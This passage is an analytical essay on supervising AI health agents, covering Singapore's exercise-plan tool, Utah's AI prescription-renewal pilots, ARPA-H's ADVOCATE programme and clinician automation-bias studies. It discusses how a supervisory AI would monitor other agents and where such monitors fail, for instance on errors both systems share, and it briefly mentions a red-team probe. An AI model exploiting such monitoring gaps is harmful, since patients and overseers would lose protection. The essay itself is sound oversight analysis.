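Not sharing the plans spares doctors many documents that they may feel obliged to read. But the doctor who set the goal then doesn't learn how the agent interpreted it unless her patient tells her. If the tool regularly turned "more exercise" into sessions that made her patients' knees ache, she would see a few sore knees over a year and might not connect them. *New Tools, Stronger Partnerships for Better Outcomes* (2026), the Agency for Integrated Care notice that GPs received in July, introduces the tool as a way to support more meaningful conversations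 about health plans. Those conversations would be easier if both doctor and patient could see the plan.

Somebody else must then look for errors across all users. David Chua of Synapxe told The Straits Times that his team would monitor the usage rate, user feedback and safety compliance. A high usage rate would show that people want the plans. Users give feedback by tapping a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon, according to HealthHub. Neither usage nor these ratings would reveal much about safety, since someone can enjoy a plan that is too hard for them.

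Safety compliance matters most of the three, but the agencies have not publicly defined it. It could mean the share of plans that obey the tool's own rules, which would miss any danger those rules overlook, or it could include injuries that users report. The privacy rules may also limit what the team can learn. HealthHub promises that the tool will not store the data used to generate a plan, and Healthier SG's *How will Health Plan AI use and protect my personal data?* promises to use personal data for no other purpose. Users may welcome both promises, but if a user got hurt, an investigator might have the plan and no record of what the user had told the tool.

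The agencies do not appear to have published any results since July. They say the trial is meant to understand what HealthHub calls "user behaviour and receptivity", and the ministry will review the outcomes before deciding whether to keep the tool. So far, the trial shows that a health ministry is willing to let an agent write exercise plans within fixed limits, but it does not yet show that the limits work.

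### Whether a tailored exercise plan is medical advice

Health Plan AI tailors exercise to a person's Health Plan, age, sex and preferences. Under the definition Vedadi and colleagues wrote for g-AMIE, this counts as individual medical advice, which Health Plan AI gives without a clinician's approval to any eligible person who opens it.

The Singaporean agencies describe the same output differently. HealthHub's *Why are the exercise plans generated by Health Plan AI safe for me to follow?* calls the plans a guide and "not a replacement for personalised medical advice", and recommends that anyone unsure what activity suits them consult a professional. The wording may matter in law, but it does little to settle whether a clinician should check the plan, because a man who receives a timetable with his own goal at the top will reasonably treat it as personal advice.

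Both designs leave diagnosis, tests and medicines to clinicians and allow software to give general information. They differ on when a clinician must approve advice. Vedadi and colleagues require approval for any individual advice, however mild. The Singaporean design puts more weight on how much harm the advice could do, so a doctor's approval of the goal is enough if the remaining choices are safe for the people allowed to use the tool.

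Basing review on potential harm makes more sense for much of what the agent decides. If a man prefers mornings and the agent moves his evening walk to the morning, that is tailoring, but a doctor has no special knowledge to bring to it, and a rule that sends her the change wastes her time. Tailoring to his health is different, because replacing squats with something gentler after he reports a knee injury requires a judgement about what the knee can bear. That judgement will often be easy, but sometimes it will depend on what the injury was, which a doctor would ask about.

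Health Plan AI handles both kinds of choice in the same few screens. A stricter version could fill in days, places and types of activity on its own, but send the plan to a nurse or physiotherapist whenever the user entered an injury or mobility problem. This would be slower and cost more, since sore knees and bad backs are common among people aged 40 to 64. But it would require far fewer reviews than approving every plan, and clinicians would review the plans where they know something the user doesn't.

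### A user with undiagnosed heart disease

The hardest test for fixed limits is a danger nobody has noticed. Suppose the 52-year-old man has a badly narrowed artery in his heart but has never had chest pain, partly because he never exerts himself enough to bring it on. Regular exercise would probably help him in the long run, but sudden hard exertion could trigger a heart attack.

He has no diagnosis, so he counts as a person without a chronic condition. His weight is within the limits, and he honestly reports no chest discomfort, dizziness, fainting or breathlessness on the readiness declaration. None of these checks stops him. If he describes himself as inactive, the rule that inactive people start with light exercise makes his plan less dangerous, even though no one knows about his artery.

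His doctor might not have found the problem either. Using the checklist for the first consultation, the doctor would learn about his smoking, his blood pressure and any sudden deaths in his family. But the checklist does not include a routine heart test, and the examination depends on the patient's history. If his check-ins since then have been by phone, nobody may have taken his blood pressure at a check-in for nearly three years.

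Prior approval would not do much better here. The physician reviewing his plan would see four walks a week for a man with no symptoms or diagnosis, and she would probably approve it. To do more, she would have to examine him, and she would have no more reason to do that for him than for thousands of other middle-aged smokers. Testing all their hearts before approving a walking plan would be expensive and would discourage many of them from starting.

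A small change to the case shows how the two approaches differ. Suppose the patient's father died suddenly at 49, his doctor recorded this, and she set a goal of 120 minutes of exercise a week without specifying the intensity. He tells the tool that he is fairly active, and it suggests a strenuous session. The agencies list the Health Plan, demographic facts and the user's preferences as the tool's inputs, and do not mention family history. A reviewer who read his clinic record could connect his father's death with the strenuous session. But the doctor could have given him much of the same protection from the start by writing "low intensity" into the goal, as in The Straits Times' example, provided that the tool follows it. That would take her a few seconds once, whereas a reviewer would have to notice the problem in every new plan.

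Symptoms might first appear in the third week, when the patient goes up a hill and feels short of breath. HealthHub advises stopping and seeking medical help, but an unfit man expects to be breathless on a hill and may carry on. The official answers do not make clear whether the tool asks about symptoms again each time it writes a plan. Asking every week, and alerting the clinic if he reports any, would protect him better than a signature given before his first walk.

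This kind of supervision therefore depends heavily on the doctor who sets the goal, and Singapore plans to give doctors more help. From early 2027, a tool called ACE-AI will help GPs identify patients at higher risk of developing diabetes or abnormal blood fats within three years, according to the Agency for Integrated Care. It might prompt a doctor to look more closely at someone like him before agreeing to an exercise goal, though it won't detect a narrowed artery.

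Another Singaporean project will reach people whom a doctor may know less well. NHG Health, a public healthcare group, will test an AI health coach with up to a few thousand users from early 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Google to partner with NHG Health on AI-powered health coach*. Users will include people who have not had their Healthier SG screenings, and older people, who will receive virtual frailty assessments and guidance on diet and exercise. Undiagnosed heart disease is more common in old age, and someone who has skipped screening may have no recent goal from a doctor for the coach to follow.

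## The case for agents that act without case-by-case review

Setting limits in advance still requires a doctor to agree on a goal with each patient, and many people have no such doctor. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) reports that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and cites national estimates from about 10% to 25%. Supporters of autonomous agents argue that, for these people, an agent should be compared with no preventive care rather than with a careful doctor. A 52-year-old smoker who never sees a doctor might gain a lot from an agent that gets most of his plan right.

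These supporters propose that clinicians check every case at first, then only a sample if the agent performs well enough. Trainee doctors earn the right to work unsupervised in a similar way.

### Too much work for one doctor

In *Revisiting the Time Needed to Provide Adult Primary Care*, Porter, Boyd and colleagues (2022) estimated that an American primary care doctor would need 26.7 hours a day to deliver all the care that guidelines recommend. They simulated lists of 2,500 patients who matched the country's adult population, worked out which services each patient was due, and added up the time. Preventive care alone took 14.1 hours a day, chronic disease care took 7.2, records and messages took 3.2, and short-term illnesses took 2.2.

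The estimate assumes that the doctor does everything herself and that every patient receives every recommended service. Halving her patient list would still leave her with more than 13 hours of work a day. But if other staff share the work, her estimated day falls to 9.3 hours, including 2 hours of preventive care. The estimate is therefore a good argument for delegating much of the work, but a nurse could do it instead of an agent.

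Supporters answer that other staff are scarce too. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) quotes an executive at Intermountain Health, one of Utah's main health systems, who expects up to 40% of today's healthcare providers to retire by 2035. He says training programmes have not grown fast enough to replace them.

### ADVOCATE and its supervisory AI

The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, is funding agents meant to act on their own between a heart patient's appointments. ARPA-H's *ADVOCATE* describes how these agents would adjust a patient's appointments, medicines, diet and exercise, and call in the clinical team when needed. The agency argues mainly that the agents would improve access to care, since nearly half of American counties have no cardiologist.

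According to ARPA-H, ADVOCATE focuses on people who have heart failure or have had a heart attack. It aims to keep them alive and out of hospital, so it is preventive only in the sense of stopping a known disease from getting worse. The healthy 52-year-old man would not qualify, although the agency hopes to eventually extend the approach to all chronic conditions. His case is also harder in one respect, because a heart failure patient who gets worse often shows it within weeks through signs an agent can watch for, such as weight gain or breathlessness.

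Three of ARPA-H's six awards went to companies building the agent that talks to patients. Atman Health is combining a spoken interface with a decision engine, based on medical evidence, that chooses the questions most likely to help. Tempus AI is extending its health app to monitor patients continuously and analyse their data more deeply when something changes. Updoc is separating the conversation from the power to act, so each action must pass rules written by clinicians before the system carries it out. Updoc's design sets limits in advance, which shows that an agent can be tightly controlled without case-by-case review.

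Two health systems, Duke University and Kaiser Permanente, will work out how to use the agents in practice. Duke will test them at five health systems and at rural sites. Kaiser plans trials that include a shadow mode. In this mode, an agent typically makes recommendations that nobody acts on, so that staff can compare them with what clinicians did.

The sixth award went to Stanford University, for a supervisory AI that will monitor the other agents once they are in use. It will have three stages, each using more computing power than the one before. An outlier filter will look for unusual behaviour, and a rule-based screen will check for known problems. An auditing agent will then research the case in depth and give its verdict on each claim, with a reason that a person can inspect.

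If an agent proposes to double the dose of a heart failure patient's water tablets, the filter might flag the increase as unusually large. A rule might then pick up poor kidney function in her last blood test, and the auditing agent could check her record and the guidelines to judge whether the higher dose made sense. This arrangement saves money because the most expensive check doesn't have to run on every message. However, if only unusual cases go on to the later stages, those stages can't catch an error that the filter doesn't flag. A missing prescription may look normal, especially if many similar patients go without the same drug.

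ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million in the first year of a four-year, $62.7 million programme. The teams building the patient-facing agents must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices and drugs, within 24 months of receiving their contracts. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory will independently evaluate technical performance and patients' outcomes. Two years is a short time to build such an agent and gather evidence on rare harms, so the FDA may have to decide how much monitoring after release can make up for gaps in the trial evidence.

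### How Utah plans to relax review

Utah is testing a simpler form of autonomy on real patients in a pilot with Doctronic, whose system renews existing prescriptions. The state has agreed not to enforce some of its professional conduct rules against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract. State and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

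Suppose the 52-year-old man lives in Utah and takes atorvastatin, a statin, and lisinopril, a blood pressure drug. His doctor has retired and he is about to run out. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out how an AI system handles his request for a renewal. He proves his identity and photographs his pill bottles. The system reads the labels and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.

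Otherwise, the system asks him why he takes each drug, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks for interactions with his other medicines. If everything fits the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. He or the pharmacist can ask for a physician at any point. The charge is $4, according to *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a note on the pilot by the law firm Dinsmore.

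The contract originally listed 192 medicines, including several statins and many common blood pressure drugs. The ban on new prescriptions and dose changes makes the system safer but weakens the argument that it helps people who lack access to care, because everyone it helps has already seen a clinician. It cannot start the man on a statin if nobody has prescribed him one before.

The contract relaxes review in three phases.

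| Phase | What physicians review | What the company must measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | How often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree, and whether prescriptions arrive |
| 2 | Every renewal for the next 1,000 patients, afterwards | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | 5–10% of renewals each month, and escalated cases each quarter | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

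None of these measures is a health outcome such as blood pressure, though the contract also calls for a yearly review of clinical outcomes. The contract sets no numerical pass marks. The state's general policy is stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinical tool ordinarily has to reach a set rate of agreement with clinicians before review is relaxed, and the office must approve the move from phase 1 to phase 2.

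The state has since tightened the rule for leaving phase 1, replacing the threshold of 250 patients overall with 250 renewals for each group of medicines. Renewals of allergy tablets therefore no longer count toward releasing blood pressure drugs, but the strength of this safeguard depends on how broad the groups are. The contract's list puts statins and most blood pressure drugs in a single cardiovascular class. If the state uses those classes, lisinopril could be released from review after 250 renewals that were mostly for statins, even though it can raise potassium and affect the kidneys in ways that statins do not.

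It is also unclear whether the contract's requirement that physicians review every case will still apply in phase 2. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in that phase.

### What the pilot has shown so far

Seven months after the partnership began, Doctronic was still in phase 1. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the physician wanted more information instead, a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

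The 97% figure is biased in the system's favor because the second physician saw only the cases that the first had questioned. Out of 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and questioned 9, and the second approved about 6 of the 9. A second physician would probably have questioned some of the 91 as well. Doctronic's own physicians reviewed the cases, and the sample was small. The state has started an independent review.

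Utah's agreement with Nolla Health, whose AI will prescribe acne treatments, requires the AI to agree with physicians at least 95% of the time before they can stop checking prescriptions in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). If Utah applied that threshold to Doctronic, the company would pass with the 97% figure but not the 91% figure. Nolla's agreement also requires that the system never miss a case it must hand to a physician. This is the better test, since a system can agree with physicians on hundreds of easy renewals and still renew a drug for the one patient whom the drug could seriously hurt.

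When the system did not recommend renewal, physicians considered its decision right in 69% of cases and too cautious in 31%. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That might spare some patients an unnecessary delay, but a system that approves more borderline cases will probably also approve more that it shouldn't. Anyone who changes the threshold should check the newly approved cases separately, because a problem among them might not show up in the overall agreement rate.

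About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported that cases where physicians and the system disagreed carried no more than minor-to-moderate risk. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

Oskowitz argues that within narrow limits the AI can be more thorough than a rushed visit (Medical Economics, 2026). The company also gave the state a study of 500 urgent care cases in which the AI's treatment plans matched clinicians' plans 99.2% of the time. The study is weak evidence that the AI can renew long-term medicines safely. The AI's main diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of cases, so in at least 18% of cases the plans must have counted as matching even though the diagnoses differed.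 That may be reasonable for two minor infections with the same treatment, but someone who renews a blood pressure drug has to notice what has changed since the last prescription.

In October 2026 the state also approved a pilot with August AI, which plans to renew prescriptions for about 148 medicines for chronic conditions, starting with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. At first, licensed prescribers will again review renewals in advance. Doctronic's original 12-month term ended the same month, and its pilot needs a new decision from the state to continue.

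### Whether ordinary renewals are any safer

In an April 2026 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, which the board had learned of only after the state made the agreement. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) acknowledges that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter. The board argued that renewing a prescription requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making" (quoted in TechTarget). A physician may need to change the dose, look for side effects or ask whether the drug still works.

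The state replied that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, which is a good defence of phase 1. But the board's objection applies most strongly to the later phases, when a patient could receive a drug before a physician reviewed the case. The state did not suspend the pilot, and the office and the board have since formed a working group.

Supporters have a better answer when they compare AI agents with how prescriptions are ordinarily renewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy points out that a covering clinician often works through a queue of requests with little review of each patient's recent tests. Telehealth companies renew medicines for people whose records they have never seen. In an emergency, Utah also lets a pharmacist supply up to 30 days of a medicine, or the amount last dispensed, without the prescriber's approval. If these are the alternatives, an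 AI that asks every patient about side effects and checks every drug interaction might be an improvement.

The office acknowledges in its memorandum that the comparison has limits. A pharmacist can talk to the patient in person and may remember him, and an emergency doctor can examine him. The history also matters most in long-term care, which Doctronic's system handles. A record of prescriptions shows that the man collected his lisinopril, but not that his kidneys have got worse or that his blood pressure is now too low. Drug Topics (2026) quotes a similar objection, that the AI cannot measure a patient's blood pressure before it renews lisinopril, whereas a pharmacist can.

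The office considered requiring access to patients' health records, but decided that this would exclude many of the people who most need the service. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and record the reason if they refuse. Part of its argument is that the approved list excludes drugs that need regular laboratory tests. Yet in the same memorandum, the office proposes a recent blood test and a physician visit after 90 days for people taking chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on the list. Extending that kind of requirement to lisinopril would be a modest burden and protect patients better than asking them whether they feel well.

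The office also weighs the harm of doing nothing. It cites an estimate that about 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, attributes about 30% of the problem to obstacles in getting the medicine, which would be some 37,500 deaths. But he includes people who can't afford their drugs, and faster renewals won't help them, so the number of lives that automatic renewal might save is smaller. Nobody has measured it.

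### How Medicare's ACCESS model rewards automation

Medicare, the US government's health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, usually pays for each service a clinician provides. Holland & Knight explain that this is a poor fit for autonomous AI because the fees reflect the clinician's work and costs at each appointment, while an agent is expensive to build but costs very little per use. Paying a fee for each use could therefore increase spending without improving anyone's health.

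Medicare's ACCESS (Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions) model pays for results in managing conditions such as high blood pressure, abnormal blood fats and prediabetes. Participating organisations receive regular payments for managing patients' conditions, but earn the full amount only if enough of their patients meet measurable targets, such as lower blood pressure.

A fixed monthly payment per patient doesn't rise when a clinician spends longer with the patient. If the payment is $30 and a clinician's time costs $150 an hour, twelve minutes would use up the month's payment. An agent could message the patient every day for much less. The lower the payment, the more an organisation gains by letting software handle most of the contact and reserving clinicians for patients who are not improving.

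Paying for results also gives the organisation a reason to care whether its agent's advice works, which a $4 renewal fee does not. But it will care most about what Medicare measures. If an agent lowers a woman's blood pressure so far that she gets dizzy and breaks a hip, she may still count as a success on the blood pressure target. Holland & Knight note that federal payment models largely do not specify who may deliver care or under what supervision. ACCESS could therefore make reducing review more profitable without settling when that is safe.

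### Mistakes that both AIs make

Critics can object that a supervisory AI may make the same mistakes as the agents it monitors. If developers trained both on mostly the same medical text, both might apply an outdated threshold for prescribing statins. If both read the same health record, both will miss an allergy that no one recorded.

If an agent makes 10 errors in 1,000 decisions and the supervisory AI catches 90% of them, only 1 error gets through. But if 5 of the 10 come from a false entry that both systems rely on, the supervisory AI misses all 5 and catches 90% of the rest, so 5 or 6 errors get through. A test using errors planted by researchers would reveal this only if they included some of the kind that both systems miss.

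Supporters can reply that the checks need not all be language models. Stanford's design and Updoc's agent both include fixed rules. If a rule requires a recent kidney test and there isn't one on file, it will block the prescription however convincing the agent's reasoning is. Supporters can add that a physician reading the same incomplete record won't know about the allergy either. Both replies are fair, but a physician can phone the patient when something seems odd, so it would be wise to give the supervisory AI a way to ask for that call.

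AI can also find what people miss. FOX 13 reports that a surgeon at University of Utah Health used a tool that found, deep in a young patient's record, that three male relatives had died of sudden cardiac death before age 40. The surgeon confirmed the history with the patient, who was then treated for a dangerous heart rhythm. The result is impressive, but it depended on access to the full record and on a doctor who followed up.

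### Harm that no audit records

Doctronic must tell the state about any complaint or adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware". But if a man's blood pressure stays too high on a renewed prescription and he has a stroke two years later, the hospital that treats him has no reason to contact the company. The absence of serious reports after three months is reassuring about sudden, obvious harm, such as a severe drug interaction, but not about harm that develops slowly.

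Reviewing transcripts has a similar weakness. Fierce Healthcare's figures show whether physicians thought a renewal was appropriate given the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask an important question, the transcript could still look complete and the renewal reasonable.

Supporters can fairly say that hardly anyone traces the harm from ordinary renewals either. Doctronic has to log every decision, so an investigator could reconstruct what the system did, which might not be possible after a hurried approval from a queue. But to find harm that develops slowly, the state would need to link renewals to hospital records and compare Doctronic's patients with similar people who renewed in the usual way. The comparison would need more patients if the harm is rare.

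### The incentive to stop checking

Companies gain financially when case-by-case review ends. Phase 1 requires a physician for every renewal, and at $150 an hour, the $4 that a patient pays buys 96 seconds of a physician's time. Doctronic also employs the physicians whose agreement helps decide whether it can move past phase 1, and though they may be honest, they know which result their employer would prefer.

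The state responds that it doesn't leave the decision to the company. The company needs the state's approval for the benchmarks and the move to phase 2, and the state audits the main figures and can end a pilot at any time. Outside evaluators will also assess new applicants. The office says it writes agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. That is hard to reconcile with a $4 fee, unless the patient pays separately for the physician's time. The agreement rate would be far more convincing if it came from independent physicians who were paid by the state and didn't know what the AI had recommended.

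Software updates are a problem even if everyone is honest. Doctronic's contract provides for regular changes to the system, including training on the results of earlier cases, but the three phases don't require physicians to resume reviewing every renewal after a major change. Unlike a trainee doctor who has earned independence, an agent may change overnight. The company could at least rerun the phase 1 cases on each new version and send any changed decisions to a physician before patients use it.

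## Do clinicians catch the errors in AI drafts?

Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals its system recommended. The agreement rate alone can't show whether the recommendations were good or the physicians let some bad ones through. To find out, researchers need cases where they know the AI is wrong, so they can count how many doctors notice.

A doctor who misses an error in an AI draft may be showing automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output without checking it closely enough to see that it is wrong. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) describes two forms of this bias. People make an error of commission when they adopt a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A doctor who approves squat jumps for the 52-year-old man with the bad knee makes an error of commission, and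 she makes an error of omission if she also overlooks the statin missing from his plan.

Some of these doctors would have made the same mistake without AI, so Rosbach and colleagues counted only cases in which an expert first judged correctly and then deferred to a wrong AI estimate. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then to repeat the task two weeks later with estimates from an image-reading AI. The AI improved the experts' results overall, but the experts abandoned correct judgements for wrong AI estimates at a rate of about 7%. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical tasks. Under time pressure, the experts did not defer to wrong estimates more often, but their mistakes were larger.

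### The Lahore trials

Most AI drafts of care plans come from language models, which can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial of how far physicians defer to a language model. The team, based mainly at the Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan, recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half the physicians got the advice unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the advice on three of the six cases.

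*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, while those given advice containing errors scored 73.3%. The difference was 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The score covered the physicians' reasoning and proposed next steps as well as their diagnoses. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the errors.

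The 14-point difference is an average over all six cases, only three of which contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the errors lowered accuracy by about 28 points in the cases that contained them. Accuracy fell even though the physicians had training and were free to ignore the advice.

A sceptic could reply that bad information misleads people whatever its source, and that a physician might do just as badly after reading a confident but mistaken referral letter from a colleague. The trial can't rule this out, because the researchers compared good and bad advice from ChatGPT but didn't give anyone the same errors from a colleague or a textbook. If the sceptic is right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for the problem, and teaching doctors about language models won't do much to solve it.

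This reply does little to help the case for prior approval, which requires that reviewers not be swayed by a bad draft, whether a human or an AI wrote it. The reply does fit one result from the g-AMIE study, in which raters approved of the reviewers' decisions even less often when humans had written the drafts.

Reviewers might do better if they were warned which drafts to distrust. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested such a warning with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. All the physicians could consult the model's advice on six cases, and the advice for three of them contained clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The rating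 was the average from three language models of different families.

Physicians with the signal scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the signal probably helps, but the gain could be small. The second trial used a different model from the first and had no group with error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the 14 points lost in the first trial the signal would recover.

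The signal can also warn a physician only about errors that the three other models recognise. They had a reasonable chance of catching mistakes that researchers had inserted on purpose, but they would probably miss an error that they shared with ChatGPT, as would supervisory AI.

### Mistakes in messages to patients

Approving a finished text is a different task from diagnosing a case. The closest test of the first task so far is a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each edited 18 drafts, four of which contained errors, before "sending" them.

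Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the four drafts. One got the name of a medicine wrong and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth offered general information about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed any given error, and only one corrected all four. Five noticed the problem with the child's message. Yet 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

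Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that treats edits as proof of careful review would count those doctors as careful.

The stomach virus reply also shows why omissions are hard to catch. It could have been good advice for another child, so a doctor had to compare it with the parent's message to see what was wrong. A reviewer faces the same difficulty with the statin missing from the 52-year-old man's plan.

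The simulation is an imperfect guide to practice. Doctors might be more alert when they know the child, or less alert when they have many messages to answer. Every message came with a draft, so the study can't show how many doctors would have missed the same signs when writing from scratch. Neither account of the study names the model that wrote the drafts.

Planted errors also don't show how often current models err, because the researchers chose to make 4 of 18 drafts faulty, and the Lahore team chose to alter half of the cases in one group. Measuring an error rate requires checking unaltered drafts. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, checked messages written by GPT-4 and judged 7% of them unsafe if sent unedited. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may do better.

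Clinicians could miss a larger share of errors as AI drafts improve. Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a reviewer who catches a third of errors when 4 in 18 drafts are faulty might catch a smaller share when only 1 in 100 is.

### When a citation supports the wrong answer

Developers often try to make AI drafts easier to check by showing the sources behind them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether this helps. They built CORA, an agent that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, searches again if it judges that it hasn't found enough, and then answers the question, citing the passages it used. In the test with physicians, the model Llama-4 Scout wrote the answers and made the errors in them.

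The 46 physicians, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions in total. They first answered alone. They then saw CORA's answer, judged whether each cited passage supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

Physicians' opinions of the citations made a large difference, as the table shows for cases where only the physician or only CORA was right at first.

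| | No citation seemed to support CORA's answer | At least one citation seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 93 of 121 (76.9%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 23 of 25 (92.0%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |

Physicians' resistance to wrong answers fell from 92% when nothing seemed to support the answer to 34.8% when a citation did. Chanda and colleagues explain that a cited passage can be about the right disease and drug without containing evidence that the answer is correct.

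Similarly, an agent that leaves out the statin could easily cite the US Preventive Services Task Force's 2022 threshold of 10%. A reviewer who opened the source would find the threshold there and might feel she had checked the draft, although that threshold was never meant for PREVENT's estimates.

The drop in resistance was measured in only 48 decisions, though, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their answer may have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to switch answers. An experiment that varied the citations would show how much of the effect comes from them. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and the textbook, so the physicians could not defer to a well-known source, as they might in a clinic.

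### How many errors review removes

Whether review reduces errors overall depends on three quantities. Let p be the share of drafts that are bad, d the share of bad drafts that the reviewer corrects, and f the share of good drafts that she makes bad. After review, the share of bad plans is

p(1 − d) + (1 − p)f

The first term counts the bad drafts she misses and the second counts the good drafts she spoils.

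Suppose 5% of drafts are bad, and the reviewer corrects 60% of the bad ones but spoils 1% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 50 are bad. She corrects 30 of these and misses 20. She also spoils 9.5 of the 950 good drafts, on average. With her review, patients receive 29.5 bad plans per 1,000 instead of 50.

Review removes pd errors and adds (1 − p)f, so it adds more errors than it removes when f exceeds pd/(1 − p). With these numbers, the limit is 0.03/0.95, or about 3.2%. The next table shows results for different error rates and levels of reviewer skill, with f held at 1%.

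| Bad drafts (p) | Share corrected (d) | Bad plans per 1,000 before review | After review | Review does net harm once f passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 200 | 88 | 15% |
| 5% | 60% | 50 | 29.5 | 3.2% |
| 5% | 33% | 50 | 43 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 60% | 10 | 13.9 | 0.6% |

When nearly all of an AI system's drafts are already correct, even a reviewer who seldom makes mistakes can do more harm by introducing errors than good by fixing them.

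Nobody has measured all three quantities for preventive care plans, but the CORA study's counts allow a rough estimate for dermatology questions if CORA's answer is treated as the draft and the physician's final answer as the reviewed version. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and physicians ended with the right answer in 31 of those, so d was about 34%. That is close to the third of faulty messages that Biro's doctors corrected. CORA was right in the other 644 decisions, but physicians ended with a wrong answer in 67 of those, so f was about 10%. Physicians finished with 128 wrong answers, compared with CORA's 92.

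The estimate of f is probably too high. These physicians had already committed to an answer and may not have wanted to drop it, while a reviewer who starts from a draft has less reason to change a good one. But that reviewer also has no answer of her own to compare with a bad draft, so d could be lower as well.

The formula also treats all errors as equally serious. If a reviewer deletes squat jumps from one man's plan and needlessly shortens another man's walks, the number of errors stays the same, but patients are better off. With the original numbers, if the errors she removes do ten times as much harm as those she introduces, review remains worthwhile until f reaches about 32%. However, needless caution also does harm in prevention. An inactive man whose reviewer tells him to get a heart test before his first walk may never start walking.

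### What review costs

At three minutes per plan, reviewing one plan for each of the 270,000 people eligible for Singapore's tool would take 13,500 hours. That is more than a year's work for eight full-time clinicians, at 1,600 hours each. Each plan lasts a week, so if everyone asked for a new one every week, the country would need about 440 full-time clinicians. Most users won't ask that often, but even one plan per person a month would require about 100.

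Reviewing 1,000 plans takes 50 hours. If 5% of the plans are bad, and a reviewer corrects 60% of those but spoils 1% of the good ones, there are 20.5 fewer bad plans after review, or one fewer for about every two and a half hours of work. If she corrects only a third of the bad plans, as the doctors did in the message simulation, it takes about seven hours to reduce the number by one. Seven hours of a doctor's time would be justified to stop a dangerous prescription, but not to fix a plan that at worst recommends walks that are too short.

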